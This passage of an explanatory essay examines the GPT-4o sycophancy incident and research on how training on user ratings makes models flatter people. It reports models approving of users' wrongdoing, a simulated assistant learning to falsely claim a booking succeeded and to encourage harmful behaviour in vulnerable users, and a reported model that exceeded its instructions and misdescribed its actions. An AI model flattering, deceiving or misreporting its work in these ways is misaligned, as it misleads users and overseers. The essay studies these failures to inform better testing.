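The order flips when w passes one third, so a developer who tested each change alone would see no problem. OpenAI's changes to memory and data weren't extra rewards, so if they contributed, it must have been in some other way.

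OpenAI knows what it changed and how it decided to release the update, but it is less sure what made the model sycophantic. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account gave an "early assessment" that several changes may have contributed, and said that user ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company could have looked for the cause by retraining the model with a different change left out each time, but neither account reports such an experiment.

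### Why the tests approved it

The new model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the experts who chat with each model before release said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

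None of the release tests measured sycophancy either, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for how its models should behave, also discouraged sycophancy.

The A/B test couldn't fill this gap, because it relied on ratings, choices between answers and how people used ChatGPT. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it during the test too. For a similar reason, the hospital score looked unbiased when its developers checked it against spending.

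OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions should outweigh good results from users. It released the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. It didn't announce the change because it expected the effect to be subtle. By the company's account, the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user complained that the model called people "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine".

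By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before a conversation) to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The incident was a big story by then, and several journalists who wanted to write about it had already contacted the software developer Willison (2025). Willison called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", but compared the longer one, published two days later, to a good report on a service outage.

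### How a weak preference becomes a habit

Sharma, Tong and colleagues had described the underlying problem 18 months earlier in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer, the assistants often apologised for a mistake they hadn't made. Claude 1.3 did so on 98% of questions. The assistants also gave a poem or an argument more favourable feedback if the user claimed to have written it.

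To find out whether human judgements encourage this behaviour, the team analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful one. They used GPT-4 to label each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of people's choices. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

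No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. This sounds harmless, but training can exaggerate a weak preference. Suppose that people choose the flattering one of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time, and that a developer trains on these choices with the KL penalty described earlier:

1. The Bradley–Terry formula gives flattery an extra reward of log(0.56/0.44) = 0.24.
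2. If training finds the best behaviour for a penalty weight λ, it multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e^(0.24/λ). With λ at 0.1, this is about 11.
3. If one answer in ten was flattering before training, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to about 11 to 9. More than half of the answers are now flattering.

With λ at 0.5, the share would rise only to about 15%. The example also leaves out people's preference for truthful answers, which usually has the opposite effect.

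Sharma and colleagues then tested cases where agreeing meant saying something false. They collected 266 common misconceptions and generated persuasive answers that agreed with them. The reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, scored these answers above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

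Human raters usually preferred the explained correction too, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers to someone else's mistake, so they had no personal reason to enjoy the agreement. They also couldn't look anything up. Some of their apparent preference for flattery was therefore probably difficulty in telling which answer was true, and raters with more time and better sources could correct that part.

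### How much of the blame belongs to ratings

Optimising for human preferences can make sycophancy more or less common. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. During reinforcement learning, two kinds became more common, although the model was already sycophantic before that training began.

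In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured when sycophancy appears in three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Before preference training, the models learned from examples of questions and good answers. By the end of that stage, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

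This is good evidence that developers need to check the example answers too. But many of those examples were written by larger models that had been through preference training, so the small models may have learned a habit that began with human ratings. The study also doesn't establish why GPT-4o became more flattering. The earlier version had already been through the usual stages of training and flattered people less, so something in the April update made a difference.

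The effect of preferences also depends on whom developers ask. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared three datasets of human choices. In all three, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in the dataset Sharma's team had used, 8.6 points in votes from users of the website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples people from five countries.

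Much of this preference was for answers that agreed with users who were right. But when users made invalid moral claims or claims about other people, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The datasets contain different conversations, so the raters may not explain the whole difference. Still, it suggests that a company can reduce the problem by choosing its raters and instructions carefully, though a thumbs-up button offers little control over either.

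### Users who reward harmful answers

A reward based on users' ratings also lets a model learn which users are easy to please. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small open model that its developer had already trained to be safe. A second language model played the users and rated the first model's answers, and the researchers repeatedly trained the first model to earn better ratings.

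In one simulation, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model reported the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object had also been rated well because people couldn't see what had really happened.

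In another simulation, users discussed problems such as drug use as they might with a therapist. Most rewarded sensible advice, but 2% rewarded the model for encouraging the harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from details about them and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate answers.

An average would hardly register this change, and standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect it. Fixing it was also difficult:

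- The researchers mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm. They did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.
- They used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead.

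Williams and colleagues simulated all their users and designed some of them to reward harm. They assumed the 2% figure without estimating how many real people would do this. If 2% of ChatGPT's users had done so in 2025, that would have been 10 million people a week. The researchers also trained their models on ratings alone, while OpenAI combined ratings with other rewards that could discourage the worst behaviour.

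Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can learn what pleases raters in general without being able to adapt to one rater's weaknesses.

### Advice that people prefer and that makes them less likely to apologise

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that real people also give good ratings to flattering advice. They first tested 11 leading models on requests for advice and descriptions of harmful behaviour. On average, the models approved of what the user had done 49% more often than people did. One set of requests consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all of them, but the models took the poster's side in 51%.

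They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chat model. The table shows how the ratings of people who got approving replies differed from those of the other group.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
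|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with varied tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

People nevertheless rated the approving replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the source more and were more willing to ask it for advice again. Neither a neutral tone nor a label saying the reply came from an AI reduced the effect on their judgement.

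The experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show how either would differ from a neutral reply. The team tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. The experiments measured people's intentions shortly after they read or chatted, and the effect was smallest in the most realistic experiment.

Even so, the results explain why a model like the April update could pass an A/B test. Users are pleased with an answer that tells them they were right. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and users may not notice the omission. Part of the harm also falls on people who don't rate the answer, such as a friend who never gets an apology.

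### What the complaints added

Users' complaints about ChatGPT contained much more information than their ratings. A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer, whereas the user on OpenAI's forum quoted the model's words and explained why such praise was manipulative, so staff could look for the same fault in other conversations.

Complaints can also cover more than one answer. A compliment may be welcome the first time, but people learn that it is worthless if the model praises everything. OpenAI acknowledged this in its first account, saying it hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. And when someone publishes a conversation, other people can judge it without being flattered themselves.

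This extra information is only part of the explanation, because the expert testers had given OpenAI a similar warning before the release. Their warning was vague, and the company could set it aside in favour of the A/B test. A few days later, users could see the problem and journalists were asking about it. OpenAI doesn't say how much the publicity influenced its decision, but the problem had clearly become harder to ignore. The company could also reverse the change easily, since it still had the previous version.

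Public complaint worked here because the flattery was obvious. It would work much less well against the behaviour in the booking and therapy simulations, where users either couldn't see the fault or liked it. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair", and people who think that have no reason to complain. Restoring the old version also couldn't remove any milder flattery from before April.

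### The case for user ratings

Discarding user ratings would still be a mistake. Williams and colleagues note that they cost companies nothing, while paid raters are expensive, and that user ratings can help a model adapt to different people's needs. These ratings also arrive continuously and cover whatever people ask about, which no team of testers could fully anticipate.

Users often know things that an expert doesn't. Someone who runs code finds out whether it works, and someone who asked for a simple explanation knows whether they understood it. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and that real use reveals subtle problems that its tests miss. It also learned that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, a use its testing had not prioritized.

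These reasons support collecting ratings more strongly than they support training on them directly. A company could instead read conversations when thumbs-down ratings suddenly rise, to find the cause. That would catch many failures without teaching the model to seek approval. Reviewers would also need to read some conversations that users liked, because reading only the poorly rated ones would miss flattery.

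OpenAI planned to keep using ratings but to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help reduce praise that people soon tire of. It may help less with bad personal advice, because someone who loses a friend after a model's reply supported their side of a dispute may never connect the loss to the reply. OpenAI also planned to let some users volunteer to test models before release, so that it would have their comments as well as ratings.

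### Tests that can stop a release

OpenAI's more important promise was to add sycophancy to its release tests. It also said it would hold back a model over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if users liked the model in an A/B test. Before the incident, OpenAI had used its deception tests mostly to track progress, and they had not directly blocked releases.

A useful test for sycophancy has to separate unjustified agreement from agreement with users who are right, as they often are. If it counted all agreement as sycophancy, a model that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta therefore labelled whether the claims in 3,298 test messages were valid, and counted only agreement that the facts didn't support or the situation didn't justify. Their automatic grader matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 sample answers.

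They used this test to measure how 14 models respond to personal information. Putting a profile of the user directly before a message increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also increased it, even when that person wasn't the user. Long, impersonal analytical text slightly reduced agreement. The users were fictional and the messages deliberately invited agreement, so the figures don't measure how common flattery is in everyday use. But they support OpenAI's suspicion that memory can make flattery worse, and are a reason for developers to test models with memory switched on.

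A test also has to affect the decision to release. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. The tests found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to describe accurately what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model anyway, because it was expected to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards.

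This is what OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o incident, and it happened before the public had used the model. However, a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions is easier for a company to reject than one that is a little too agreeable. Users may enjoy the agreeable model and come back more often, so a company that held it back would lose some of their approval.
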